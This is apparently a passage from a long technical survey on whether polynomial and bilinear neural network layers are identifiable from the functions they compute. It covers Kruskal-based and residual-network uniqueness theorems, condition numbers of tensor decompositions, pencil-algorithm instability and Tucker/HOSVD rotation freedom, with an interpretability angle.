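2. Show that small changes in q and in W_L cannot cancel in the output, apart from rescaling. By the assumption, any other small change in the earlier weights changes q, and so it changes the output too.
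3. Since this is a statement about the rank of a Jacobian, one example of the earlier weights is enough. Choose matrices that copy m coordinates and set the rest to zero, where m is the smallest width so far. The activations turn the copied coordinates into x₁ᴿ, …, x_mᴿ, where R is the product of the earlier exponents.
4. Let a generic matrix V mix these powers to form q. If we rename x₁ᴿ, …, x_mᴿ as inputs, the last two layers are a network with one hidden layer and m inputs, for which the pair condition supplies the required rank. A further calculation extends the result from changes in V to arbitrary changes in q.

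The theorem is most useful for networks whose widths never increase. If the input and hidden layers all have width at least two, squaring is enough in every layer, except that a network with one output needs an exponent of 3 in its last hidden layer. This result settled a conjecture about the dimension of neurovarieties. For example, a digit classifier with widths 784, 256, 64 and 10 and squaring activations has 217,728 weights. Its neurovariety has dimension 217,408, which is the number of weights minus the number of hidden units (320).

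Identifiability is harder to guarantee when widths shrink to a bottleneck and then grow again, because the bottleneck limits every later layer. If the bottleneck has d_b units, the Kruskal-based condition for a later hidden layer of width d_ℓ and exponent r_ℓ is d_ℓ/r_ℓ ≤ d_b − 1. A layer of 64 units after a bottleneck of 16 would need an exponent of at least 5. Stronger uniqueness theorems allow an exponent of 2 in later layers of up to d_b(d_b − 1)/2 = 120 units. A squared layer directly after the bottleneck cannot be identifiable if it has more than 136 units, because quadratic forms in 16 variables make up a space of dimension 136.

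A constant input can also absorb the biases of a deep network if every hidden layer gets an extra unit that passes the constant on, which works because 1ʳ = 1. The enlarged weight matrices contain a row of fixed zeros and a one, so they are not generic, and Usevich and colleagues have to show that the theorems still apply. For one hidden layer, they use an invertible change of the input coordinates to turn the structured matrices into generic ones without affecting uniqueness. For deeper networks, they use a modified induction. Networks with quadratic activations, non-increasing widths and at least two outputs remain finitely identifiable when biases are included. The highest-degree terms of the output are the function of the same network with its biases removed, so they depend only on the weights.

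### Networks with a neuron to spare

These guarantees don't cover a set of measure zero, which includes every function that a narrower network could compute. If we add a hidden neuron to a network and set its incoming weights to zero, its outgoing weights can take any values without changing the function. Usevich and colleagues conclude that one surplus neuron in any hidden layer gives a function infinitely many inequivalent representations.

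A unit with no input is easy to find and delete, but the lemma has a less obvious consequence. In a network with a unique representation, the units of each hidden layer must compute linearly independent polynomials of x. Otherwise one could express one unit through the others and remove it, which would show that the layer had a neuron to spare. Consider a layer whose four units compute

x₁², x₂², (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)².

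Every unit is active and no two are parallel, but the outputs of the last two add up to twice the sum of the outputs of the first two. Adding 2t to the weights out of each of the first two units and subtracting t from the weights out of each of the last two therefore leaves the next layer's input unchanged for every t.

The lemma is consistent with the localisation theorem because a narrower network cannot represent a generic function of the wider one. But training does not select for generic functions. If a network is wider than its task requires, a good solution could be close to a function that a narrower network computes. The wider network's weights would then be poorly determined, even though its architecture is identifiable.

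### Two deep representations of one function

A function can also have two representations that are both free of surplus neurons. Usevich and colleagues give the example

f(x) = ((x₁² + x₂²)², (x₁² − x₂²)²),

which a network with two squared hidden layers of width two can compute in either of these ways:

| | First hidden layer | Inputs to the second activation | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | x₁² and x₂² | x₁² + x₂² and x₁² − x₂² | The two squares |
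| Network B | (x₁ + x₂)² and (x₁ − x₂)² | x₁² + x₂² and 2x₁x₂ | The first square, and the first minus the second |

Network B gives the right second output because

(x₁² + x₂²)² − (2x₁x₂)² = (x₁² − x₂²)²,

the identity that generates Pythagorean triples. All the weight matrices are invertible and have two rows and two columns, so every pair of layers satisfies Kruskal's condition. The second pair is therefore unique as a function of two free inputs. In the deep network those inputs are polynomials in x, and the function of x alone does not reveal which polynomials they are. Someone who took the units of the first hidden layer as features would find x₁ and x₂ in one network and x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ in the other.

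Usevich and colleagues conjecture that such coincidences are exceptional, and that every architecture satisfying the conditions of their localisation theorem is globally identifiable. For the small architecture of the example we can check this by hand. Let l₁ and l₂ be the linear forms in the first layer, and let W₂ have rows (a, b) and (c, d), so that the second activation squares

g₁ = al₁² + bl₂² and g₂ = cl₁² + dl₂².

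Suppose all three weight matrices are invertible. A rival network must then square quadratic forms whose squares are combinations of g₁² and g₂². If both coefficients of αg₁² + βg₂² are nonzero, it factors into two combinations of g₁ and g₂, possibly with complex coefficients, that are not proportional to each other. The product of two such forms in two variables is a square only if each factor is itself a square, and the only squares among the combinations of g₁ and g₂ are multiples of l₁² and l₂². So αg₁² + βg₂² must be a multiple of l₁²l₂². The terms in l₁⁴ and l₂⁴ have to cancel, which means that

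αa² + βc² = 0 and αb² + βd² = 0.

These equations have a nonzero solution only if ad = bc or ad = −bc, and ad = bc would make W₂ singular. The rival network therefore also squares g₁ and g₂ if ad + bc ≠ 0, and its first layer must use l₁ and l₂. So the conjecture is true for this architecture. In Network A, a = b = c = 1 and d = −1, so ad + bc = 0.

### Global identifiability at high degrees

Massarenti and Mella prove global identifiability at any depth for networks with at least two outputs, provided that every earlier width is at least two and that the exponent at a hidden layer of width n is at least 2n − 1. With one hidden layer, the bound follows because the powers of 2n linear forms, no two of them proportional, are linearly independent if the exponent is at least 2n − 1. If two sets of n units computed the same function, they would give a linear relation among at most 2n powers, so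 the sets must consist of the same units up to scale. The proof for deep networks applies this kind of independence to one hidden layer after another, starting with the last. Since the widths must be at least two, the exponents must be at least 3, so the theorem doesn't cover networks that square their units.

High exponents help because they rule out identities like the Pythagorean identity, a linear relation between three squares. By a theorem of Newman and Slater, the r-th powers of k polynomials are linearly independent if no two are proportional and r is greater than k(k − 2). For three polynomials, this is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem. Other researchers had already used Newman and Slater's result to prove identifiability for networks of powers, with exponents that grow as the square of the width.

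*Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions and Identifiability of Deep Neural Networks* studies whether the same holds for a generic polynomial activation σ, which is a sum of several powers of z. If two networks compute the same function, subtracting one from the other gives a linear relation between terms σ(pⱼ) and σ(q_k), where pⱼ and q_k are the polynomials that enter the last activation in each network. If distinct polynomials always gave linearly independent terms, each pⱼ would have to equal some q_k. One could then match the last layers, remove them and repeat the argument. The paper conjectures that this independence holds once the degree of σ is large enough relative to the number of polynomials. It proves a weaker version, in which the required degree may also depend on the degrees of the polynomials. This version is enough to prove identifiability for networks with one hidden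 layer, or with activations whose degree grows from layer to layer.

Two months later, Chang and Hendi (2026), in *Linear Independence of Polynomial Compositions with Bounded Input Degree*, removed this dependence and so settled the question for deep networks without biases. Let D be the largest width before the output. For a generic activation with σ(0) = 0 and degree at least

10D² − 9D + 4,

the function determines the weights, up to the order of the units, exactly when no unit is inactive or redundant. An inactive unit has only zero weights going in or only zero weights coming out, and a redundant one has the same incoming weights as another unit of its layer. Rescaling is no longer a symmetry, because σ(αz) is not a multiple of σ(z). The theorem names its exceptions among the weights precisely, so one can check a trained network against the list. The price is an activation of degree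 26 for networks of width two, and of far higher degree for wider ones.

Convolutional networks are also identifiable when the activation is a high-degree power or a generic polynomial. More recently, Hendi, Persson and Larfors studied the geometry of group-convolutional networks, which respect a chosen group of symmetries.

### Skip connections

A skip connection adds the input of a layer to its output. Dahlgren, Marchetti and Kohn (2026), in *Polynomial Residual Networks Are Generically Identifiable*, study networks of constant width d built from such layers:

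f_ℓ = f_{ℓ−1} + σ(W_ℓ f_{ℓ−1} + b_ℓ), with f₀ = x.

If σ squares its input and there are no biases, the function of a generic network determines every weight matrix up to the signs of its rows. The signs remain free because (−z)² = z². Reordering or rescaling the units is no longer possible, because unit i writes to coordinate i and the skip connection fixes what that coordinate means.

A network with one input and two layers shows how this works. With weights a and b it computes

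x + (a² + b²)x² + 2a²b²x³ + a⁴b²x⁴.

Dividing the last coefficient by the one before it gives a²/2, and subtracting a² from the coefficient of x² gives b². Without skip connections, the same weights would produce a⁴b²x⁴, from which we could recover only the product a⁴b².

The general proof compares degrees. Let p be one coordinate of W_L f_{L−1}, and let u be the same coordinate of f_{L−1}, so that this coordinate of the output is p² + u. If a second network has the same output, with p̃ and ũ in place of p and u, then

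(p − p̃)(p + p̃) = ũ − u.

For generic weights p has degree R = 2^{L−1}, and none of the other polynomials has a higher degree. The terms of degree 2R in p² and p̃² must agree, so p and p̃ have the same leading part up to sign, and one of the factors on the left has degree R. All the polynomials vanish at x = 0, so the other factor is either zero or has degree at least one. In the second case the left side would have degree at least R + 1, but the right side has degree at most R. So p̃ = ±p and ũ = u. Since f_{L−1} equals x plus terms of higher degree, its coordinates are linearly independent, and p determines its row of W_L up to sign. One can then remove the last layer and repeat the argument for the one before.

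Dahlgren and colleagues prove similar results for other activations. Odd powers leave no freedom at all, and neither does a generic polynomial of degree five or more. With biases, a pure power needs an exponent of at least 3. None of these bounds depends on width or depth, unlike those for networks without skip connections:

| Theorem | Architecture | Freedom left for generic weights | Lowest degree covered at constant width 512 |
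|---|---|---|---|
| Usevich and colleagues | Powers | Finitely many inequivalent settings | 2 |
| Massarenti and Mella | Powers, at least two outputs | Order and scale of units | 1,023 |
| Chang and Hendi | Generic polynomial, no biases | Order of units | 2,616,836 |
| Dahlgren and colleagues | Powers with skip connections, no biases | Signs of rows | 2 |

At some exceptional weights, the function does not determine the weights. Suppose the first layer of a network with two coordinates leaves x₁ unchanged and adds α²x₁² to x₂, and the second layer adds another β²x₁² to x₂. The output depends only on α² + β², so infinitely many choices of α and β give the same function. In other examples, a whole row of weights can move from one layer to the next without changing the function.

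Weights like these have measure zero, but training may still be drawn to them. For the network with one input, write c₂, c₃ and c₄ for the coefficients of x², x³ and x⁴. The neurovariety is the surface

c₃³ − 4c₂c₃c₄ + 8c₄² = 0.

It is singular along the line c₃ = c₄ = 0, which the network reaches when a or b is zero. Dahlgren and colleagues point out that if a target is drawn at random from a distribution covering the whole space of coefficients, the nearest function the network can compute has a positive probability of lying on this line. Fitting by least squares can therefore switch off a whole layer, even though almost no setting of the weights does so. The function then no longer determines which layer is active.

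### What stacked bilinear layers add

Each neuron in a bilinear layer multiplies two projections of its input instead of using one. Kruskal's condition fails for these layers, so the pair conditions that Usevich and colleagues derive from it cannot be used. Dimension counts show that a single wide bilinear layer is generically identifiable, and one could try to build a localisation theorem on those counts. The special weights in the existing proof are available to bilinear layers, because a neuron with l = r squares its projection. However, the calculation that extends the result to arbitrary changes in q would have to be redone for products, and there seems to be no published version.

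The down-projection D creates a difficulty even if every neuron squares a single projection. In a stack of two such layers, D₁ and L₂ affect the function only through their product L₂D₁. With 2,048 neurons per layer and a bond of width 512, this product is a 2,048 × 2,048 matrix of rank at most 512. The localisation theorem covers a network with widths 512, 2,048, 2,048 and 512 and an unrestricted middle matrix, because the pair with 512 inputs, 2,048 squared units and 512 outputs is finitely identifiable and remains so with more outputs. But matrices of rank at most 512 have measure zero among all matrices of that size, so a generic theorem could fail for every one of them. The proof may well carry over, since its special weights have ranks no larger than the smallest width and so could come from a stack with a bond of 512. Even then, the function would determine L₂ and D₁ only up to an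 invertible matrix X on the bond.

The closest result for networks with a residual stream is by Dahlgren and colleagues, whose layers have no down-projection and as many units as the stream has coordinates. A bilinear block computes x + D((Lx) ⊙ (Rx)), usually with more neurons than coordinates, and each neuron writes in its own direction. Reordering and rescaling the neurons are therefore symmetries again. The argument from comparing degrees is also much weaker, because it relies on each coordinate of the stream receiving a single power. In a bilinear block, each coordinate receives a weighted sum of thousands of products, which can be split in many ways. Dahlgren and colleagues leave networks of unequal widths to future work.

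Expanding two residual blocks shows what a theorem would have to establish. Let S₁(x, y) and S₂(x, y) be the symmetric bilinear maps given by the symmetrised tensors of the two blocks, so that block i adds Sᵢ(x, x) to its input x. Together the blocks compute

x + S₁(x, x) + S₂(x, x) + 2S₂(x, S₁(x, x)) + S₂(S₁(x, x), S₁(x, x)).

The quadratic part contains only the sum of the two maps, so only the last two terms can distinguish them. Both terms vanish if the second block reads none of the directions that the first writes to. A neuron could then sit in either block, or be divided between them, without changing the function. When the second block does read what the first has written, the cubic and quartic terms may well determine S₁ and S₂ for generic weights, as they do with a single input, and the single-layer theorems would then identify the neurons within each block. However, none of these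 theorems shows that S₁ and S₂ can be recovered from the composite function.

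## How sensitive the factors are to small changes in the tensor

A uniqueness theorem applies to two decompositions of exactly the same tensor, which is rarely what we have with trained networks. Training stops short of an exact minimum, a second run ends at a slightly different function, and fitting fewer terms than the layer has neurons gives only an approximation. We would therefore also like to know whether two layers that compute almost the same function have almost the same neurons.

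A sum of rank-one terms can be close to a measured tensor while its terms are far from the true ones. *A condition number for the tensor rank decomposition* (Vannieuwenhoven, 2016) gives an example from chemistry. Light shone on a set of mixtures produces a tensor of emission intensities, which ideally has one rank-one term for each fluorescent compound. Measurement adds a small error, and analysts often stop once their fitted sum is close to the measured tensor.

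### The condition number

The condition number κ of a decomposition T = t₁ + … + t_r measures how much a small change in T can change the terms. It is the largest possible ratio of the total change in the terms to the change in T, in the limit as the change in T shrinks to zero. The total change in the terms is the square root of the sum of the squared sizes of the individual changes.

Tangent spaces make this computable. Let Uᵢ be a matrix whose columns form an orthonormal basis of the tangent space at tᵢ. For a term a ⊗ b ⊗ c with vectors of length one, the columns are the term itself and the tensors a′ ⊗ b ⊗ c, a ⊗ b′ ⊗ c and a ⊗ b ⊗ c′, where a′, b′ and c′ run through orthonormal bases of the directions perpendicular to a, b and c. Place these matrices side by side to form U = [U₁ … U_r]. If the vector z holds the coordinates of a small movement of all the terms, the tensor changes by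 Uz. The length of Uz is at least σ_min(U) times the length of z, with equality in the worst direction, so

κ = 1/σ_min(U),

where σ_min is the smallest singular value. Vannieuwenhoven's original version measures movements of the factor vectors. The version above, which measures movements of the rank-one terms, comes from Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2016), in *The condition number of join decompositions*. Their formula also covers sums of terms from other smooth families, including block terms. For a bilinear layer one can therefore use the symmetrised tensor S and the tangent spaces of whole neurons.

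The best possible value of κ is 1, which a decomposition reaches if every two of its terms are perpendicular in at least three modes. If the decomposition belongs to a continuous family, like the rotations of two squares, κ is infinite. Multiplying one term by a constant doesn't change its tangent space, so κ stays the same. But the bound is on absolute error, and the same absolute error matters more for a neuron with a small output.

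The definition of κ has three limits that matter for networks. It is local, so a finite κ does not rule out a second decomposition elsewhere, as with generic 4 × 4 × 4 tensors of rank six. It describes only very small changes. It also assumes that the changed tensor still has rank r, but noise usually changes the rank.

When the tensor does not have rank r exactly, one looks for the nearest tensor that does, and the sensitivity then also depends on the curvature of the set of rank-r tensors. For example, if a point lies inside a circle of radius 1, at distance h from the circle, moving the point sideways by a small δ moves the nearest point on the circle by δ/(1 − h), which is 10δ when h = 0.9. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2019), in *The condition number of Riemannian approximation problems*, derive a condition number that includes curvature. They recommend the simpler condition number,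 without curvature, if the true object fits the model and only the data are noisy, and the one with curvature if the model itself is an approximation. Cutting a layer from 2,048 neurons to 500 is an example of the second case.

### Two terms at a small angle

Take the tensor a ⊗ a ⊗ a + b ⊗ b ⊗ b, where a and b have length one and meet at an angle θ. Working out the singular values of U gives

κ = 1/√(1 − c(s² + √(c² + s⁴))), with c = cos θ and s = sin θ.

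This is 1 at 90°, about 19 at 30° and about 530 at 10°. For small angles it is close to 2√2/θ³, with θ in radians, so halving the angle makes the decomposition eight times as sensitive.

The cube comes from the error of the trapezoidal rule. Let p be the unit vector halfway between a and b, let q be the unit vector perpendicular to p in the same plane, and define

f(t) = (p + tq) ⊗ (p + tq) ⊗ (p + tq).

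Up to a negligible change in length, the two terms are f(ε) and f(−ε) with ε = θ/2. The trapezoidal rule estimates f(ε) − f(−ε) from the derivatives at the two ends, and for this f the error is exactly

f(ε) − f(−ε) − ε(f′(ε) + f′(−ε)) = −4ε³ q ⊗ q ⊗ q.

Every tensor on the left lies in the tangent space at one of the two terms. The left side therefore describes a joint movement in which one term grows, the other shrinks and both turn slightly. This movement has length about √2, but the tensor changes by only 4ε³. Dividing the length of the movement by the change in the tensor gives about √2/(4ε³) = 2√2/θ³.

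The effect is easy to see at 10°. The tensor has a length of about 2, and we add 0.001 q ⊗ q ⊗ q, a change of 0.05 percent. The new tensor still has rank two, and one can compute its decomposition exactly:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Length of first term | 1 | 0.65 |
| Length of second term | 1 | 1.35 |
| Angle of a from p | 5° | 7.2° |
| Angle of b from p | −5° | −3.5° |

The terms have moved by 0.49 in total, close to the 0.53 that κ predicts. Their lengths have changed much more than their directions, and their sum has hardly changed. Treating the two terms as a single feature would give a stable result.

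Unlike uniqueness, stability depends on the choice of inner product. Stretching the q direction by a factor of 11.4 makes a and b perpendicular, and κ falls to 1. But the same stretch increases the size of the change from 0.001 to 1.5, while the tensor's terms now have length 2.8. The condition number of a layer after a learned embedding therefore depends on the basis that training happened to produce for the bond, even though the factors are covariant. The average change in the layer's output over real inputs might be a more natural measure of a small change.

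### Nearly parallel neurons

The same calculation applies to a layer with squared hidden units, whose terms have the form d ⊗ l ⊗ l. Two units can be similar in their output vectors, their input vectors or both. The table gives κ for a pair of units when the similar vectors meet at the stated angle and the others are perpendicular.

| Angle | Output vectors similar | Input vectors similar | Both similar |
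|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 2.7 | 5.6 | 19 |
| 10° | 8.1 | 47 | 530 |
| 1° | 81 | 4,600 | 532,000 |
| Small θ | √2/θ | √2/θ² | 2√2/θ³ |

Each mode in which the terms are nearly parallel contributes one power of 1/θ to the sensitivity. Moderately similar input vectors add little sensitivity if the units write to different outputs. The factors are most sensitive when units are near-duplicates, with nearly the same vectors in every mode.

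Adding neurons appends columns to U, which cannot raise its smallest singular value, so a layer's condition number is at least that of its worst-conditioned pair of neurons. It can be much higher, because neurons can be degenerate as a group without any two of them being similar. For example, in the earlier layer with outputs x₁², x₂² and (x₁ + x₂)², any two weight vectors are at least 45° apart, but κ is infinite.

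However, a large κ may reflect instability in only a few neurons. If two near-duplicates are perpendicular to all the other neurons in every mode, their instability doesn't affect the others. *Which variables of a numerical problem cause ill-conditioning?* (2025) computes a separate condition number for each factor of a Tucker decomposition. One could do the same for each neuron by computing the largest singular value of the rows of U's pseudo-inverse that belong to it.

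A bilinear neuron has a further weak point, because its two input vectors come from factoring a quadratic form. Suppose a neuron computes x₁², so that l and r are both (1, 0). Subtracting 0.0001x₂² gives

x₁² − 0.0001x₂² = (x₁ + 0.01x₂)(x₁ − 0.01x₂).

A change of 0.0001 in the interaction matrix moved each input vector by 0.01, and a change of 0.000001 would move them by 0.001. The ratio of the movement to the change grows without limit as the change shrinks. If we add 0.0001x₂² instead, the form has no real factors. When a neuron's input vectors are nearly parallel, its matrix can be stable even though its split into l and r is not, so the quadratic form is the safer unit to use.

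### What random tensors suggest

Computing κ for a tensor is harder than decomposing it, because the formula uses the terms of the decomposition. Mathematicians have therefore studied what value of κ to expect in random cases, which depends on what is drawn at random.

In *On the average condition number of tensor rank decompositions*, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018) draw the factors at random, with independent Gaussian entries. For n₁ × n₂ × 2 tensors with two or more terms, the average κ is infinite. They conjecture that it is finite if all three dimensions are at least 3 and the number of terms is below some limit. The table above suggests why a mode of dimension two is different. The chance that two random lines in a plane meet at an angle below θ is proportional to θ, while κ grows at least like 1/θ. The chance that κ exceeds a large number x therefore falls no faster than 1/x, which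 is too slow for a finite average. In n₃ dimensions, the chance of such a small angle is proportional to θ to the power n₃ − 1, so nearly parallel lines are much rarer when n₃ is at least 3.

The average κ can be infinite even when κ is small for most tensors. For example, suppose two terms are perpendicular in the first two modes and have random vectors in a third mode of dimension two. The angle between the lines through these vectors is uniform between 0° and 90°, so the median κ is only 1.85, and κ exceeds 100 in fewer than one case in a hundred. The average is infinite because of the rare cases where the angle is tiny. But with more terms, high values can become common. For 7 × 7 × 2 tensors with seven random terms, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven found a 10 percent chance that κ exceeds 10,000 and a 1 percent chance that it exceeds 400,000.

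In *The average condition number of most tensor rank decomposition problems is infinite*, Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2019) draw the tensor itself from a Gaussian density on the set of tensors of rank at most r. This gives more weight to tensors in which two long terms nearly cancel. They prove that the average condition number κ is infinite for rank two. For higher ranks, their proof assumes that every dimension is at least 3, and that generic uniqueness holds both for r terms in the given format and for r − 2 terms in a format smaller by two in each mode. A 512 × 512 × 512 tensor with 2,048 terms meets these assumptions.

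To look at the whole distribution, they generated Gaussian tensors in five small formats, keeping 100,000 of the required real rank in each. In every format, the chance that κ exceeds x falls roughly as x raised to a power between −0.69 and −0.64, which again means an infinite average. Typical values differ greatly between formats. According to the fitted curves, 10% of 2 × 2 × 2 tensors of rank two have a κ above about 15, while 10% of 5 × 4 × 3 tensors of rank six have a κ above about 4,300.

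The results for directions are better. The angular condition number measures only how far the normalised terms move. Its average is finite for rank two, and in the experiments its tail falls with an exponent between −1.6 and −1.9, which suggests a finite average at higher ranks too. This fits the example at 10°, where the lengths were affected most. Since features are usually directions, the angular condition number may be more relevant to interpretability. Beltrán and colleagues recommend computing the directions first and then solving a linear least-squares problem for the lengths.

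Neither random model describes a trained layer. Random vectors in 512 dimensions are unlikely to nearly coincide, so whether a real layer is well conditioned depends mostly on how strongly training correlates its neurons.

### Algorithms that combine slices

Even a well-conditioned decomposition can be computed inaccurately if the algorithm magnifies errors. Simultaneous diagonalisation is such an algorithm because it computes the first factor matrix from only two weighted sums of slices, known as a matrix pencil. This amounts to decomposing an n₁ × n₂ × 2 tensor, whose condition number can be far higher than that of the original.

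Consider

T = e₁ ⊗ e₁ ⊗ e₁ + e₂ ⊗ e₂ ⊗ e₂ + e₃ ⊗ e₃ ⊗ e₃,

which has κ = 1. Suppose the weights are x = (1, 0.999, 2) and y = (1, 1, 1). The combined slices are then diag(1, 0.999, 2) and the identity, and the eigenvalues for e₁ and e₂ differ by only 0.001. If errors put 0.0005 in the two entries of the first matrix that link e₁ with e₂, the eigenvectors turn by 22.5 degrees. The separate slices of T would have distinguished e₁ from e₂ without difficulty, but the algorithm has discarded that information.

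Beltrán, Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven (2018), in *Pencil-based algorithms for tensor rank decomposition are not stable*, prove that for every pencil-based algorithm there is an open set of rank-r tensors on which it is unstable, given n₁ × n₂ × n₃ tensors with n₁ ≥ n₂ ≥ n₃ > r + 1. The proof starts from a tensor with orthonormal vectors in every mode, so that κ = 1, and chooses the third-mode vectors so that the two weighted sums map them all to proportional vectors. The pair of matrices then has infinitely many decompositions. For tensors within a small distance ε of this one, κ stays close to 1, but the algorithm's error exceeds what κ would justify by a factor of at least a constant times 1/ε. Exact arithmetic in the later steps would not remove this error, because the first factor matrix is already wrong.

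The proof assumes that the algorithm's weights are chosen independently of the tensor. Choosing them at random avoids any particular bad tensor, but with many terms some eigenvalues will still lie close together. Beltrán and colleagues show that if the third-mode vectors after the reduction are Gaussian, κ exceeds 4r² with probability at least about 5 percent for large r. With 512 terms, 4r² is over a million, which corresponds to a loss of about six digits. Double-precision arithmetic carries about 16 digits, so enough would remain, and the paper's experiments on random decompositions suggest a loss of only a few digits. But if the tensor is known to only three digits, even that loss would leave few or no accurate digits in the factors.

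This affects anyone who refits a layer's tensor, and probably also the overcomplete algorithms that include a simultaneous diagonalisation step. It does not affect the decomposition the trained weights already provide. A common precaution is to use the algorithm's output only as the starting point for an iterative fit to the whole tensor.

### A robust version of Kruskal's theorem

The condition number measures how much a given decomposition can move when the tensor changes slightly. Ruling out a very different decomposition of a nearby tensor requires a robust uniqueness theorem, which Bhaskara and colleagues proved for Kruskal's condition.

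The τ-robust k-rank of a matrix replaces linear independence with a quantitative condition. It is the largest k such that every set of k columns has a smallest singular value of at least 1/τ. For example, two unit columns at an angle of 10° have a smallest singular value of 0.12, so they count as independent only if τ is at least 8.1.

Suppose T has a decomposition into R terms with factor matrices A, B and C, whose robust k-ranks, for parameters τ_A, τ_B and τ_C, satisfy Kruskal's condition. Suppose also that the columns of these matrices have bounded length. Take any accuracy ε′ between 0 and 1, and any other sum of at most R terms whose vectors also have bounded length. If this sum differs from T by at most

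ε = ε′ / (R⁶ · ϑ_A · ϑ_B · ϑ_C),

then each of its factor matrices is within ε′ of the corresponding matrix of T, after reordering and rescaling the columns. Here ϑ_A is a polynomial in τ_A, the dimension of the first mode and the bounds on the column lengths, and ϑ_B and ϑ_C are the same for the other modes.

The bounds on length exclude sums in which huge terms nearly cancel. The main achievement is the polynomial form of ε. A direct adaptation of Kruskal's induction loses a factor of about τn at each step, so after k steps the original error would have to be below 1/(τn)ᵏ. This is exponentially small because k is usually proportional to n. Bhaskara and colleagues found a different induction that does not accumulate errors.

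In statistical estimation, a polynomial bound means that a polynomial number of samples is enough, but the error it allows for a given layer can be very small. With 100 terms, R⁶ is 10¹², so even ignoring the bound's other factors, the theorem guarantees an accuracy of 0.1 only if the tensors agree to within 10⁻¹³. The known bound is worse at higher orders, since for ℓ modes it contains ε′/R raised to the power 2^ℓ. These are worst-case guarantees, and real decompositions may tolerate much larger errors. The theorem is also subject to Kruskal's limit on the number of terms, so it does not cover a layer with four times as many neurons as inputs.

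### Evidence from networks

There seem to be no published measurements of the condition number κ of a CP or block term decomposition for trained network weights. *The Condition Number as a Scale-Invariant Proxy for Information Encoding* (2025) studies the ordinary condition number of weight matrices, the ratio of the largest to the smallest nonzero singular value, which can be misleading about a decomposition's sensitivity. A factor matrix with columns e₁, e₁, e₂ and e₂ has an ordinary condition number of 1, but its repeated columns can make a decomposition infinitely sensitive. A factor matrix with columns e₁ and 0.001e₂ has an ordinary condition number of 1,000, although rescaling a column does not change κ.

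The nearest evidence concerns sums that approach a tensor of higher rank while their terms grow without limit. Breiding and Vannieuwenhoven's 2016 paper proves that κ then grows without limit too. The survey *Tensor Methods for Language Models* warns that, because such sums exist, a best approximation with a fixed number of terms may fail to exist on a set of tensors of positive volume. *Neural Learning of Fast Matrix Multiplication Algorithms* (2026) reports what looks like this behaviour in networks that learn to multiply 3 × 3 matrices. With 23 terms, the terms stayed bounded and the error fell to machine precision. With 22 terms, the error fell only as the terms kept growing, and it was still 0.2 when they were about as large as those in the 23-term solution. The paper notes that this does not prove that the terms diverge, or that no exact solution with 22 terms exists. If terms of opposite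 sign keep growing when a layer's decomposition is shortened, the individual terms may mean little.

Stability is even less well understood for stacks of layers. Malgouyres and Landsberg (2018), in *Multilinear compressive sensing and an application to convolutional linear networks*, study deep networks without activations whose layers have a fixed structure, such as convolution. They call features stably defined if any two settings of the weights that fit the data to within a small error η differ, after rescaling between layers, by at most a constant times η. For convolutional networks, they give a simple test that sets every weight to one and feeds in a single spike. If the output contains anything other than zeros and ones, different paths through the network overlap and the weights are not identifiable. Most architectures used in practice fail this test.

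For those that pass, the error bound contains the factor m^(1−K), where K is the number of layers and m is a lower bound on the largest weight in each convolution kernel. With m = 0.1, each additional layer makes the guarantee ten times weaker. Malgouyres and Landsberg suggest that activation functions help, but their theorem does not cover polynomial ones.

For a single wide layer, a partial measurement would take little computation. A layer with 2,048 neurons has about 2.1 million pairs, and the condition number of a pair of rank-one terms depends only on the angles between their vectors in the three modes. The pair with the largest condition number gives a lower bound on κ for the tensor T and shows which neurons to treat as a group.

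## Rotation freedom in Tucker decompositions and the search for a simple core

When two neurons are nearly parallel, noise can turn their vectors a long way while the plane the vectors span hardly moves. A Tucker decomposition describes a tensor by such subspaces instead of by single rank-one terms. The psychologist Ledyard Tucker developed it in the 1960s for data such as the scores of many people on many traits, measured by several methods. It writes a third-order tensor as

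T_ijk = Σ_pqr g_pqr a_ip b_jq c_kr,

where the numbers g_pqr form a smaller P × Q × R tensor G, the core, and the matrices A, B and C have P, Q and R columns. The entry g_pqr is the strength with which column p of A, column q of B and column r of C act together.

### What the decomposition determines

For any invertible P × P matrix X, replacing A by AX⁻¹ and the core by g′_pqr = Σ_s X_ps g_sqr leaves T unchanged, because X and its inverse cancel. The other two modes have the same freedom. If the core is as small as possible, the spaces spanned by the columns of A, B and C are unique. Their bases are arbitrary, because the core can be adjusted to fit any choice, as *Tensor Decompositions for Signal Processing Applications From Two-way to Multiway Component Analysis* (2014) explains.

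For a bilinear layer, the unique part is the input space the layer reads and the output space it writes. Knowing these subspaces is useful if the layer reads only 50 of its 512 input dimensions. But a layer with 2,048 neurons will normally use all 512, so the subspaces contain no information and everything of interest is in the core, which depends on the bases.

A CP decomposition is a Tucker decomposition with P = Q = R and a superdiagonal core, in which only the entries g_ppp can be nonzero. In *Uniqueness of Three-Mode Factor Models with Sparse Cores*, Kiers, ten Berge and Rocci (1997) explain that this constraint usually worsens the fit but makes the vectors unique under mild conditions. The constraint removes the rotation freedom because almost any change of basis X would put nonzero entries off the diagonal. An overcomplete layer doesn't fit this scheme. A superdiagonal core for 2,048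 neurons would be 2,048 × 2,048 × 2,048, which is larger than T itself. Changing the basis of a 512 × 512 × 512 core gives only 512 vectors per mode, too few for every neuron to have its own.

### The higher-order singular value decomposition

One way to choose the bases is the higher-order singular value decomposition (HOSVD), which De Lathauwer, De Moor and Vandewalle (2000), in *A Multilinear Singular Value Decomposition*, developed from Tucker's model:

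1. For each mode, arrange the tensor as a matrix whose columns are all the vectors one gets by varying that index and holding the others constant.
2. Compute the singular value decomposition of this matrix, and use its left singular vectors as the basis for the mode.
3. Express the tensor in the three new bases, which gives the core.

The core is all-orthogonal, meaning that the entrywise products of any two different slices along the same mode sum to zero. The slices are ordered by decreasing Frobenius norm, and these norms are the singular values of the mode. For a matrix, the core is diagonal, but the core of a higher-order tensor usually has nonzero entries everywhere.

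If the singular values within each mode all differ, the basis vectors are unique up to sign. If some are equal, the basis vectors that share a value can be rotated freely among themselves. *Classification of Arbitrary Multipartite Entangled States under Local Unitary Equivalence* (2011) shows this freedom for the complex tensors of quantum physics, where phases replace signs.

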